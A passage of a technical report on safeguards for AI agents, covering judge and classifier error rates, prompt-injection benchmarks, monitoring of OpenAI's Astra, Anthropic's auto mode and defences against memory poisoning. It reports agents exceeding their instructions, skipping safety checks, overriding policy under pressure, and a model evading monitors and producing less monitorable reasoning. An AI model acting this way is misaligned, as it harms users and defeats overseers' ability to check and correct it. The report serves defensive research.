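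An exact check can help here because P1 concerns only unapproved recipients, so the guard can look up each recipient before it calls the judge. If 9,000 of the emails go to approved recipients and the judge is equally accurate on the other 1,000, it still catches nine violations but wrongly blocks only about 10 emails, so nearly half of its alarms are correct.

How much better could a cleverer judge do? Ray answers this for a single decision, using a standard result in statistics called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Let $I$ be the information available before the action runs, such as the judge's score or the full text of the email. For a miss rate $\beta$, define

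$$\mathrm{roc}_I(\beta)=\min_g \Pr[g \text{ blocks}\mid \text{permitted}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr[g\text{ allows}\mid\text{violation}]\le\beta,$$

where $g$ ranges over every decision rule that uses only $I$, including rules that decide partly at random. Ray's Theorem 2 holds that this minimum is exactly the lowest false-block rate any guard can reach. A vote among several models, or a wrapper around one of them, cannot go below it if it uses the same information.

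The best rule ranks each possible piece of evidence by how much more common it is among violations than among permitted actions, and blocks from the top of the ranking. Here is an invented judge with three scores that produces the error rates above:

| Score | Share of violations | Share of permitted emails | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 70% | 0.2% | 350 |
| Medium | 20% | 0.8% | 25 |
| Low | 10% | 99% | 0.1 |

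Blocking emails with high or medium scores gives a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-block rate. To cut the miss rate to 5%, the guard must also catch half of the violations that scored low. Because it decides from the score alone, it has to block half of all low-scoring emails, which raises the false-block rate to 50.5%. It would then stop about 5,000 permitted emails to catch, on average, half a violation more.

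Better information can improve the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Ray shows that if $I'$ contains everything in $I$ and more, then $\mathrm{roc}_{I'}(\beta)\le\mathrm{roc}_I(\beta)$ at every miss rate. This result applies to the best possible rule, but an actual judge can get worse when it has more to read. Anthropic found that adding the agent's messages and tool results lowered its classifier's performance on cases where the agent had exceeded its instructions. Removing the user's messages gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

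Misses also accumulate over a session. If an agent proposes $H$ violations, and the judge misses each one independently with probability $\beta$, at least one gets through with probability

$$1-(1-\beta)^H .$$

If a monitor misses 10% of attempts and each miss is independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten attempts gets past it. Independence is a strong assumption, because a judge that recognises an attempt once will probably recognise a close copy. The calculation is still a good reason to limit retries, as Claude Code does.

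### Choosing a threshold from examples

A judge that returns a score needs a threshold above which the guard blocks. Ray sets it with conformal calibration, a statistical method that needs no model of how the scores are distributed. The developer collects $n$ actions known to break the rule, scores them with the judge and chooses an acceptable miss rate $\tau$. The threshold is the $k$-th lowest of those scores, with

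$$k=\lfloor (n+1)\tau\rfloor .$$

The guard blocks every action that scores at or above the threshold. If the next real violation comes from the same source as the $n$ examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold and the guard misses it is at most $k/(n+1)$. With 35 examples and a target miss rate of 10%, $k$ is 3 and the chance of a miss is at most 3 in 36, about 8%.

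This guarantee limits violations but not false blocks. When $k$ is zero, the method meets the target by blocking every action, so the assistant can't send any email. A 5% target needs at least 19 examples to avoid this. If the 5% applies to a whole session of 20 actions, Ray's basic method divides it by 20, and the developer needs at least 399 examples. Calibrating on whole sessions avoids the division but requires comparable sessions. In either case, the guarantee assumes that future violations will resemble the examples, and a new agent, a new group of users or a deliberate attacker can break that assumption.

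Ray tested 23 judges, from small open models to commercial ones, on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted attacks that Shi and colleagues used to test Progent. Of the instructions, 97 came from ordinary users' tasks and 35 from attackers. The probability that a judge gave a random attack a higher score than a random ordinary instruction ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, where guessing would give 0.5. No judge was reliably better than Gemma-2-9B, an open model of moderate size that scored 0.81, and larger models did not consistently beat smaller ones.

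The judges looked much less useful after calibration. Ray calibrated on half of the data at a time, which left 17 or 18 attacks. A target of missing at most 5% of attacks requires 19, so all 23 judges blocked everything at that target. At a 10% target, Gemma missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of ordinary instructions. At a 20% target, it missed about 14%, but because there were so few attacks, the uncertainty range reached 26%, above the target.

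The test was hard because the judges saw the instructions without the preceding conversation, and some attacks look harmless out of context. In a separate test, Ray built 123 pairs with identical tool calls and text, in which the instruction came from the user in one version and from a tool's output in the other. A judge that ignored the source would do no better than chance. A model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 pairs, but a model with 3 billion gave both versions the same score in 108. This suggests that information about the source helps a judge that can use it, which the smaller model mostly could not.

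Results on one kind of violation also transfer poorly to another. Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful content, caught 85% of the violations in a small set that Ray assembled by hand, but only 54% of the AgentDojo attacks, at nearly the same false-block rate.

### When blocking changes what the agent tries next

All of these tests score a fixed list of actions, but a guard in use affects what the agent does next. If it blocks an email, the agent may give up, ask the user or try to do the same thing with another tool. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically when nothing is blocked and whose judges have identical error rates. After a block, one system stops safely and the other proposes another violation. The second needs more intervention to keep it safe, but no amount of data collected without blocking can distinguish the two.

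Ray then ran a Qwen agent with 7 billion parameters through 949 AgentDojo episodes under each of three conditions:

| Condition | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No judge | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped nearly all the attacks, but it did so by blocking most of what the agent proposed. In the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a judge, it blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge's reduction in attacks could be due to chance. Since the two judges used different thresholds, the comparison doesn't show that a smaller model makes a safer judge.

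A paired rerun of 389 episodes shows how blocking can redirect an agent. With the smaller judge in place, 34 attacks that had succeeded without it failed, but five that had failed succeeded. With the larger judge, 29 attacks switched from success to failure and 22 from failure to success. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between runs, which Ray could reduce but not eliminate. Gemma, the reference judge in the test of fixed instructions, did no better in live use. At its strictest setting on the banking tasks, it blocked 35% of calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to nine out of 144. Anyone choosing a judge therefore needs to test it with blocking on and measure completed tasks as well as attacks.

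### OpenAI's monitors and less readable reasoning

OpenAI paused internal use of its long-running model after the incidents it described in July 2026. Before restoring limited access, it replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the session monitor and other safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low severity. It published neither a miss rate nor a false-alarm rate. One missed command would have ended every process the agent had permission to end on that machine. It did no damage only because it timed out, so a low severity rating can reflect luck as well as the model's behaviour.

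By September, OpenAI had extended monitoring to all tool-using work by Astra, inside the company and among customers. It also reported that Astra's chain of thought was substantially less useful for detecting misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The reasoning contains less incriminating information, and Astra has more control over what it writes there. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. It can also complete many more tasks than its predecessors with reasoning switched off, a setting that OpenAI does not currently plan to offer. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning during training, and is still investigating why the reasoning became less useful for monitoring.

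Reading the actions alongside the reasoning does not fully make up for the loss. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's finding that full-context monitoring, which OpenAI uses in production, is also significantly less effective on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

This makes one of the encouraging figures in the same card harder to interpret. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had both models produce the next turn with simulated tools, and ran its monitor over the results. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. Astra's lower count could mean that it behaved better or that the monitor detected less of its misbehaviour. OpenAI's other evaluations support the first explanation, since Astra respected security restrictions more often, though it also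 mentioned more often that it might be being tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment, meaning the model's own disposition to behave as intended, the primary means of preventing such behaviour, and monitoring an additional layer.

### Anthropic's error rates for auto mode

Anthropic has published more detailed error rates than OpenAI. Its auto mode allows file reads, searches and edits inside the project without consulting the classifier, which judges most other actions in two stages. The first stage is a fast yes-or-no filter that is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model processes the same input again, this time reasoning before it answers. Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. It measured misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to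 send data outside.

| Stage | Ordinary calls blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The harness blocks an action only if it fails both stages, so the second stage can only reduce blocks. It removes about 95% of false blocks but more than doubles the misses. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 real cases, so it is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way.

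In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent, which is the kind of error monitors are supposed to be good at avoiding. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorise overwriting the project's history. Rewording the classifier's instructions to fix this did more harm than good.

Harder cases produce much worse figures. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of 128 scenarios that varied, among other things, how much damage an action could do. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, or 81%, and blocked 19.8% of the permitted ones. The miss rate was higher partly because some actions never reached the classifier, but the classifier still missed 70.3% of those that did. The 70.3% and Anthropic's 17% both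 depend on the actions chosen for the test, so neither is a general property of the classifier.

Anthropic has since improved auto mode. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company, inserted into real coding sessions. The improvement came mainly from giving the classifier more facts, such as whether a code repository is public, which is the kind of gain that Ray's theorem allows for. The attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects from the agent unprompted, so the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

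The case for a fallible monitor is strongest when it is compared with the person it replaces. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, a research firm replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were probably less careful because they were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

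## The case for putting rules and permissions in memory

Much of what a user tells an agent over several weeks never becomes code. Suppose the user of the email assistant tells it in the first week that it may pay the builder's invoices without asking, except for work on the roof, which she wants to inspect first. A guard could enforce this only if a program could tell which invoices concern the roof and whether she has inspected it. Few people would write that program for one remark, and the user will make dozens like it. The alternative is to save the remark in memory and add it to the assistant's context whenever an invoice arrives.

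*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that carry information from one task to the next. It calls the case for such agents strong because they avoid repeating work, adapt to a particular user or codebase and improve with experience without retraining. They may keep preferences, open commitments, permissions and past mistakes as well as facts. Developers of coding agents already rely on something similar when they put a project's rules in a file that the harness loads into the context. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of such files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. Those rules work only if the model follows them, which the next section examines.

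Ding and colleagues warn that an old record can keep shaping actions long after anyone last considered whether it should, so they do not conclude that storing a permission is enough. For example, a summary from months ago may override fresh evidence just because it matches the search better.

### Five conditions on stored permissions

To make stored permissions manageable, Ding and colleagues model each item in memory as a record with eight fields:

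$$s = \langle v, a, c, m, p, r, k, \tau \rangle .$$

Here $v$ is the content and $a$ is the authority that lets it influence actions, such as a grant from the user. The scope $c$ covers the users, tools and times the content applies to, and $m$ records whether anyone may revise it. The provenance $p$ lists the content's sources and later changes, and $r$ links it to the decisions it influenced. The kind $k$ marks it as evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment, and $\tau$ is a timestamp. According to the survey, most memory systems represent only $v$ explicitly. Such a system might store "pay the builder's invoices" without recording who gave the instruction, which account it applies to, or when it expires.

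The survey then names five invariants, conditions that every operation on memory should preserve. The last column gives examples for the email assistant.

| Invariant | Requirement | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Authority monotonicity | A record influences an action only while a current permission covers it, and authority never silently grows back | The assistant pays the builder under an approval that the user has withdrawn |
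| Scope non-expansion | No operation silently widens the people, tools or tasks a record applies to | One user's approval covers a payment from a colleague's account |
| Deletion propagation | Deleting a record also removes it from summaries, search indexes and other copies | The builder's phone number survives in an old summary |
| Provenance preservation | Shortening or merging records keeps enough about their sources to check the result | Nobody can tell whether an account number came from the user or from an invoice |
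| Rollback traceability | Every action links back to the records that justified it | After finding a false account number, nobody can list the payments that relied on it |

The conditions on authority and scope prohibit certain actions, so a guard can check them whenever the agent writes, retrieves or acts. Deletion propagation requires a program to find and remove the copies, which can't be done by refusing the agent's calls. Deletion propagation can also conflict with provenance. Ding and colleagues point out that a log nobody can alter makes tampering evident but makes a genuine request to forget harder to honour.

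Research has concentrated on storing and retrieving information. Of the 435 works coded in the survey, 269 deal with retrieval, 72 with authority, 66 with forgetting and 27 with any form of rollback. Ding and colleagues describe their collection as a scoped map of the literature, so these counts do not measure how deployed products behave.

### What the store's interface can enforce

Microsoft has described two incidents that show the limits of relying on the content of a memory. Both involved its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. In one, the agent had instructions to deallocate virtual machines (take them out of service) only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent found a memory of a similar case in which deallocation had been safe, and it went ahead with the deallocation.

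The agent used its memory of an earlier case in place of the missing checks. No attacker was involved, and Microsoft does not suggest that the memory was false. A guard that required five passing results from the current run would have blocked the call, regardless of what the agent remembered.

In the other incident, the agent found a credential in a customer's code repository, repeated it in its investigation report and stored it in memory with a note not to use it. The note may well have discouraged later use, but the credential was now in two more places that nobody would think to check when replacing it. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model reads them.

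The text in a memory store can only influence the model, but the program that reads and writes the store can refuse a request. If that program is the agent's only route to the store, it can enforce rules about who reads a record and who changes one. Filtering by the user's permissions would work roughly as follows:

1. The model writes a search query, and the harness attaches the identity of the person the agent is acting for. The model does not supply the identity.
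2. The interface looks up which records that person may read.
3. It searches only those records and returns the matches.
4. The harness adds the matches to the context.

If $M$ is the store and $A(u)$ is the set of records that user $u$ may read, the model receives only records in $M \cap A(u)$, even if an attacker's text caused the model to write the query. The agent can't disclose a record it never received, so the interface is a guard in this report's sense for reads. The AWS and SANS guidance on company records is based on the same principle.

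When several people share an agent, writes to memory need the same controls. Otherwise, someone with few privileges could change the agent's behaviour in a way that persists and later affects an administrator's session. Microsoft therefore uses the caller's role to decide, before the agent starts reasoning, which memory is visible or writable. Ordinary users can chat with the agent but cannot change its shared behaviour, while operators can manage shared settings. The agent must never expand a caller's authority, though the environment may restrict it.

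Permissions are harder to apply to a record that the agent derived from several others. A summary of ten documents might contain one line that the current user isn't allowed to read. Shah and Kathrotia describe a system for a shared store of analytical results that restricts retrieval according to the database columns from which each entry came. It blocked the measured leakage, but only when the store had recorded 75–90% of those derivations. The check took at most 13.8 microseconds, so most of the difficulty lies in keeping the records. Ding and colleagues add that retrieval benchmarks usually score whether the right content comes back. A system would therefore pass even if it returned that content to a user who isn't allowed to read it.

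### How merging memories changes their authority

Memory systems usually use a language model to condense conversations into short facts, preferences and rules instead of keeping them whole, a step called consolidation. If the user says that their builder's new account number is 1234, the memory may read "The builder's account number is 1234." An invoice that makes the same claim may produce the same sentence, although only the user's statement should authorise a transfer. The memory no longer shows what its source was allowed to authorise, a failure that *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls authority collapse. This can happen even when the claim is true and contains no hidden instruction.

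To measure the effect, Zhan and colleagues added seven kinds of claim to each of 50 customer-service conversations, giving 350 pairs. Both versions in a pair have the same claim and later task, but the user states the claim in one, while in the other it comes only from a source that cannot authorise the later action, such as a third-party report or the assistant's own suggestion. They then combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory products, with seven models.

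Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations, but on average a combination gave too much authority to 17.8% of the unauthorised claims. Averages for individual models ranged from 5.2% for GPT-5.5 to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The remaining combination avoided it by discarding all 350 unauthorised claims. Across the whole test, the models kept 26% of such claims and discarded the rest. About two thirds of the claims they kept lost the limits of their source.

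Further tests separated forgetting from careful record-keeping by changing the instructions:

| Instructions to the memory-writing model | Unauthorised claims kept | Unauthorised claims given too much authority | Authorised claims kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep durable, useful information | 25.3% | 21.6% | 58.0% |
| Also keep the tested claim | 83.5% | 55.8% | 98.2% |
| Also keep the claim's source and any endorsement | 82.5% | 9.9% | 98.6% |

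Asking the model to record the source helped a great deal, but about a tenth of the unauthorised claims still gained authority.

Zhan and colleagues next gave memories directly to the seven models and recorded whether the models acted on them. An authority label here is a mark, stored with a memory, that shows what the memory may justify.

| Memory given to the model | Forbidden actions taken | Authorised actions completed |
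|---|---:|---:|
| Claim without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim with a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Claim with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim with its source and a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Without the source, the models could not tell authorised claims from unauthorised ones and acted on both at nearly the same rate. The general warning suppressed good and bad actions equally. Labels let the models distinguish the claims but did not force them to comply. Given the bare claim and a correct label, GPT-5.4 mini still took the forbidden action in 33.1% of cases, whereas most of the other models did so in under 2%. A guard that read the label and refused the call would remove the need to rely on the model to obey it.

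The system also has to assign the labels correctly. In a test of the whole process, Zhan and colleagues had a model identify the message that supported each memory, and code then labelled the memory according to the message's speaker. User statements could authorise an action, while assistant statements and tool results could be kept only as context. Forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, and completed authorised actions went from 139 to 140.

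Shah and Kathrotia summarise this by saying that labels eliminate the unauthorised actions. That is accurate for that setup, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model that follows labels closely, but the seven-model test shows that it is not true of every model. Labels also cannot restore what was discarded during consolidation, when the memory writer kept only 256 of the 350 claims that the user had authorised.

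### Tracing a memory back to its sources

A label based on who wrote a memory becomes ambiguous when an agent saves its own summary of a stranger's document. The agent wrote the summary, but the stranger may have determined what it says. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) therefore records both the author of each memory and the sources it was derived from.

When the agent saves a memory, MemLineage stores the writer's identity, fingerprints of the source data and of the context, a trust level, and a list of the earlier memories in the context. It signs the record with the writer's key and adds a fingerprint to a log that only grows. Each link to an earlier memory $p$ has a weight $w(p,c)$ between 0 and 1, which estimates how much $p$ influenced the new memory $c$.

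Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so a higher number is less safe. The new memory takes the worst level among the earlier memories $P_c$ whose weight exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{trust}(c) = \max_{p \in P_c} \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau]\cdot \mathrm{trust}(p).$$

Ouyang and Hou prove that a memory is untrusted if a chain of links above the threshold leads to it from an earlier untrusted memory (level 2 or 3). Each such link passes the level on, and taking the maximum prevents trusted sources from lowering it.

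The guarantee depends on the weights. In one simulated case, the weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each successive summary, reaching about 0.31 at the fourth link and 0.22 at the fifth. With a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted mark survives four summaries and disappears at the fifth. Worse, the rule treats a memory as fully trusted if none of its links exceeds the threshold. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that an attacker could exploit this by getting the links scored low, and that reversing the default would block more legitimate actions. The simplest setting gives everything in the context a weight of 1, which avoids the gap but marks some harmless memories as untrusted.

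Before a sensitive action, a gate checks the trust marks on the memories that the call's arguments refer to, rather than relying on the model's report of which memories it used. Separate rules set which sources may supply each argument. For example, an outside to-do list may be in the context when the agent pays a bill, but it may not supply the recipient's account. If a trusted bill contains the correct account, the gate can substitute it and let the payment proceed.

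In scripted tests of three kinds of memory poisoning, where an attacker gets misleading content into the store, every attack succeeded without a defence. Signatures alone stopped only one kind, because the other two produced validly signed records. The full system stopped all three, which confirms that the mechanism works as designed. Trials with live models were small. GPT-5.3-Codex took the forbidden action in 5 of 20 trials without the defence and in none with it, but zero observed failures are compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. On six banking tasks under attack, the version that substitutes trusted values completed five, and no attack succeeded. The undefended agent completed two, and one attack succeeded. These tests used the benchmark's own correct answers in place of a trusted bill, a source that a real installation would have to obtain and label itself.

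MemLineage also assumes that an attacker can neither alter the harness nor obtain the signing keys. Even if both assumptions hold, it would probably not have stopped Microsoft's agent from deallocating the machine. That agent's mistake was to use a past case in place of a safety check, and Microsoft gives no sign that the memory of that case came from an untrusted source.

### Confirming a value before the agent reads it

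A planted memory can lead the agent to make a bad decision without supplying any of the arguments, so a gate that checks arguments may miss it. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping untrusted memories out of the main model's context. What the user types and the exact values that someone confirms count as trusted. All tool results start as untrusted, as does text the user pastes, since a pasted email may come from anyone.

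In one of their worked examples, the agent searches the web for a dentist and finds a page with a planted instruction. The harness stores the page as untrusted, and the agent receives only an acknowledgement. In a later session, the user asks the agent to email the dentist's number to her sister:

1. The agent asks the store for the number. A second model, which has no tools, searches the untrusted records.
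2. The agent receives an opaque handle, which stands for the result without revealing it. The handle looks the same even if the search found nothing.
3. The agent proposes an email with the handle as its body.
4. The interface displays the exact text behind the handle, its source and the user's request to whoever makes the decision, which may be a person or another model.
5. If the text is the planted instruction and the reviewer rejects it, no email leaves. If it is the phone number and the reviewer accepts it, the email goes out, and the store keeps a trusted copy for use with the email tool.

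Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this interface and have checked the proofs for the single-user system with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The first is that every argument reaching a sensitive tool is either an exact value the user typed or an exact value that someone approved for that tool. The second concerns two runs with the same starting state as the agent sees it, the same typed input, the same random choices and the same schedule, but possibly different untrusted memories. Let $D_i$ be the complete record of what the interface displayed and what the reviewer decided in run $i$, and let $B_i$ be the main model's behaviour in that run. The theorem is

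$$D_1 = D_2 \;\Rightarrow\; B_1 = B_2 .$$

In other words, an untrusted memory can change what the agent does only by changing something in that record.

The theorems assume that the interface displays values faithfully and labels sources correctly. They do not show that the reviewer decides well, and there is some reason to doubt it, since Anthropic found that users approve the great majority of permission prompts. Jiang and colleagues tested different reviewers on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark that plants content in one session and triggers it in a later one. Attacks on one undefended agent with ordinary retrieval succeeded in 80% of cases. With a reviewer that approved everything, attacks succeeded in 0–10% of cases, depending on the main model. No attack succeeded when the reviewer was always right, when the main model checked itself, or when either of two small Qwen models was the reviewer.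 The tests did not include attackers who adapt their text to fool the reviewing model.

PerMIT's effect on usefulness depended on the main model and the reviewer. Compared with an undefended agent using ordinary retrieval, PerMIT with a perfect reviewer raised the main utility score from 82 to 96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but lowered it from 99 to 86 for GPT-5.4. With Kimi K2.5 as the main model, replacing the perfect reviewer with the larger of the two Qwen models cut the score from 90 to 50.

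An approval also remains valid after the occasion it was given for. PerMIT ties each approval to an exact value and a tool, but not to a task, a time or the other arguments of the call. If the user approves the builder's account number and the amount of 400 euros for the transfer tool, the agent could later repeat the payment without asking again. Preventing this requires a running total or a count of uses, which a later section covers.

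In memory shared by many users, PerMIT lets a value skip further confirmation once enough of them have approved it. In a test with communities of agents, none of 12 planted entries reached that status. The filter may lower task scores, though. In communities of 90 agents, all three models scored higher on average with the unfiltered collections than with the filtered ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 0.88 against 0.80. The collections also differed in length and content, so the filter may not explain the whole gap.

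### Permission to read and permission to send

Once an agent has legitimately read a record, the store's interface cannot control where the information goes next. An assistant may need a user's income to fill in a loan application, but that does not entitle it to send her income to a shop in a message. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this gap in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, using invented user profiles that contained age, gender, income bracket and occupation. They asked five model configurations to prepare a tool call for a product offer, and added an outside memo claiming, with varying degrees of pressure, that the offer required those details.

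Half of the 120 resulting calls contained information that the benchmark's policy prohibited for that purpose. Rates for individual models ranged from 20.8% to 75.0%. Stronger privacy instructions in the prompt cut the overall rate from 66.7% to 26.7%. Under the strongest instructions, the two DeepSeek models included no prohibited information, but three Claude models included some in 8 of 18 calls. Six calls for each Claude model are too few to compare the models with confidence. Dong and colleagues captured the proposed arguments without sending them anywhere.

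Dong and colleagues propose a guard that checks where each value came from, the purpose of the call, its destination and the field that will hold the value. For the email assistant, such a guard could let the user's phone number go to the builder to arrange a visit but keep it out of a supplier's marketing form. The provenance recorded when the agent saved the number would supply one of the facts the guard needs. Dong and colleagues also count information derived from a protected value as a disclosure, so matching exact text would not be enough. An age group that the model worked out from the user's age would violate the policy even if the age never appeared in the call.

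## Whether an agent keeps a rule that it is only shown

Developers write a project's rules for Claude Code in a file named CLAUDE.md. They can also configure controls that block an action, such as permission rules for particular commands. The 84–96% figure in the previous section comes from *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026), which measured how many of the written security rules had a matching control.

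Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files from GitHub and extracted 4,661 lines or sentences with words such as "must" or "never". A language model marked 870 of them as security rules and found a matching control in Claude Code's documentation for 16.6% of those rules. Two security practitioners then labelled a sample of 180 without seeing the model's answers or each other's. They counted a match only if a control covered the whole rule, including any conditions and who must approve the action, and by that standard Yan estimates that only 4.4% of the rules had a match. For example, a permission rule can block the exact command in "Do not run rails credentials", but "Never commit secrets or tokens" has no matching control because the built-in controls check commands and file paths and don't read what the agent commits.

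These percentages cover only the rules that the keyword search found. In 50 files that an annotator read in full, the search found about two thirds of the rules. The percentages also don't show how well protected the projects were, because Yan did not check whether developers had switched on the matching controls or whether they enforced other rules with their own scripts.

### Four ways to give an agent the same facts

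In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested how well agents follow written rules. They kept the rules fixed and varied how the agent learned what the rules implied at each point. The agent runs a purchasing project with steps such as selecting a vendor and obtaining an insurance certificate. Over 44 turns, a scripted user asks for steps out of order and revises the plan once. Under its brief, the agent must perform each step once and may repeat a step only on an explicit order. Some requests are traps, such as a second mention of a step the agent has already finished.

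Zhang and colleagues write the state of the project as

$$G=(V,E,\sigma,\alpha),$$

where $V$ is the set of steps and $E$ records which steps must come before which. The status $\sigma$ of each step is to do, blocked, done or cancelled, and $\alpha$ contains the finished steps that the user has ordered the agent to repeat. To carry out a step, the agent writes a line with the step's code from the brief and a work-order number that is new for each request. This line serves as a receipt. Only a valid receipt marks a step as done, so the agent can't change the state by claiming to have finished something.

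The agent received the state in one of four ways:

1. With the transcript alone, it had the brief and the conversation and had to work out the state itself.
2. With the checklist, it also received an accurate list of every step's status at each turn.
3. With the directive, it received one line about the requested step in place of the checklist, for example that the step was already done or that the agent should execute it now.
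4. With the guard, it received the same directive, and the harness also refused to record any action that the state forbade.

The directive and the guard both need a matcher, a separate call to the agent's own model that decides which step the user means and whether the user is ordering a repeat. The same model also extracts the steps and prerequisites from the brief, so its mistakes in either task can affect the directive and the guard. The checklist comes from the test's own correct records instead.

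An episode succeeds only if the agent makes no mistake in any of the 44 turns. The table gives the share of successful episodes for ten-step projects, and each figure is based on 128 episodes. The models are Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.6-35B, open models with 235 billion and 35 billion parameters.

| What the agent received | 235B, no reasoning | 235B, reasoning at each turn | 35B, no reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
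| Transcript alone | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Directive | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Directive and guard | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

In one episode with the large model and no reasoning, the agent obtains the insurance certificate at turn 15. At turn 20, the user asks it to sort out the delivery insurance and gives a new work-order number, but does not order a repeat. The agent should confirm that the step is done. With the transcript alone, it records the step a second time. With the checklist, it writes that the step is marked as done, then records it again. With the directive, which tells it what the record implies, it replies that it has already completed the step and needs to do nothing more. With the guard in place, the agent quotes the old receipt, so the guard has nothing to refuse.

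The guard's score of 0.98 mostly measures whether the guard's records are right. It is little evidence about the model, because an agent with no memory that tried to carry out every request would score 0.99 behind the same guard. The main scoring also lowers the other three conditions' scores by counting a receipt as an action even when the agent quotes it while declining a request. When Zhang and colleagues stopped counting those quotes as actions, the transcript scored 0.50, the checklist 0.79, the directive 0.90 and the guard 0.98. The checklist looks much more useful under this scoring, though about one episode in five still contained an error. The gap between the directive and the guard was no longer statistically reliable.

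Zhang and colleagues also tried memory in place of the checklist. When five retrieved exchanges replaced everything in the transcript except the brief and the most recent part, the agent failed all 128 episodes, mostly by leaving requested steps undone. Adding the same exchanges to the full transcript raised the success rate from 0.38 to 0.67. An agent that kept its own status list reached 0.70, higher than with the accurate checklist under the main scoring. But in 24 of the 26 cases where that agent repeated a step on the turn that mentioned it, its list already showed the step as done.

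### When a guard adds little, and when it does harm

Reasoning before each reply narrowed the gaps considerably. In the ten-step projects, the differences between neighbouring conditions were no longer statistically reliable. In projects with 15 steps and more prerequisites, the large model with reasoning scored 0.63 from the transcript, 0.88 with the checklist, 0.95 with the directive and 0.93 with the guard. A stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, used reasoning and the transcript alone to succeed in all 32 episodes when the brief stated the rule about repeats, but in only 16 when it didn't. This is the best evidence that a capable model can keep a rule it has only read, although 32 episodes are too few to rule out a failure rate of roughly 10%.

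A guard also blocks little if the agent rarely proposes a forbidden action. Zhang and colleagues built a guard from the written policy in the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. The guard checked each change to a booking against 16 rules and the current database. Every agent had the full policy in its prompt. They compared the guard with two weaker measures. One showed the agent what the rules implied for the booking, and the other refused a forbidden change once but allowed it if the agent repeated the request.

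| Large model, 100 conversations each | Tasks completed correctly | Forbidden changes made |
|---|---:|---:|
| Policy in the prompt only | 39% | 26 |
| Relevant state also displayed | 52% | 4 |
| Warning that the agent can override | 49% | 8 |
| Guard | 54% | 0 |

The test was too small to show whether the last three differed in task success, so displaying the state may have helped customers about as much as enforcing the rules. The measures differed more in how many forbidden changes got through. The agent usually overrode a warning after pressure from the simulated customer. In one conversation, it went ahead with an ineligible cancellation as a goodwill gesture because a colleague had supposedly promised it.

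The same guard made almost no difference to the 35B model, which completed 73.0% of tasks without it and 75.5% with it. Only 7 of its 200 unguarded conversations contained a violation that the rules could catch, compared with 24 of 100 for the larger model. Most of the smaller model's errors were wrong flights, payments or passenger details in changes that the policy allowed.

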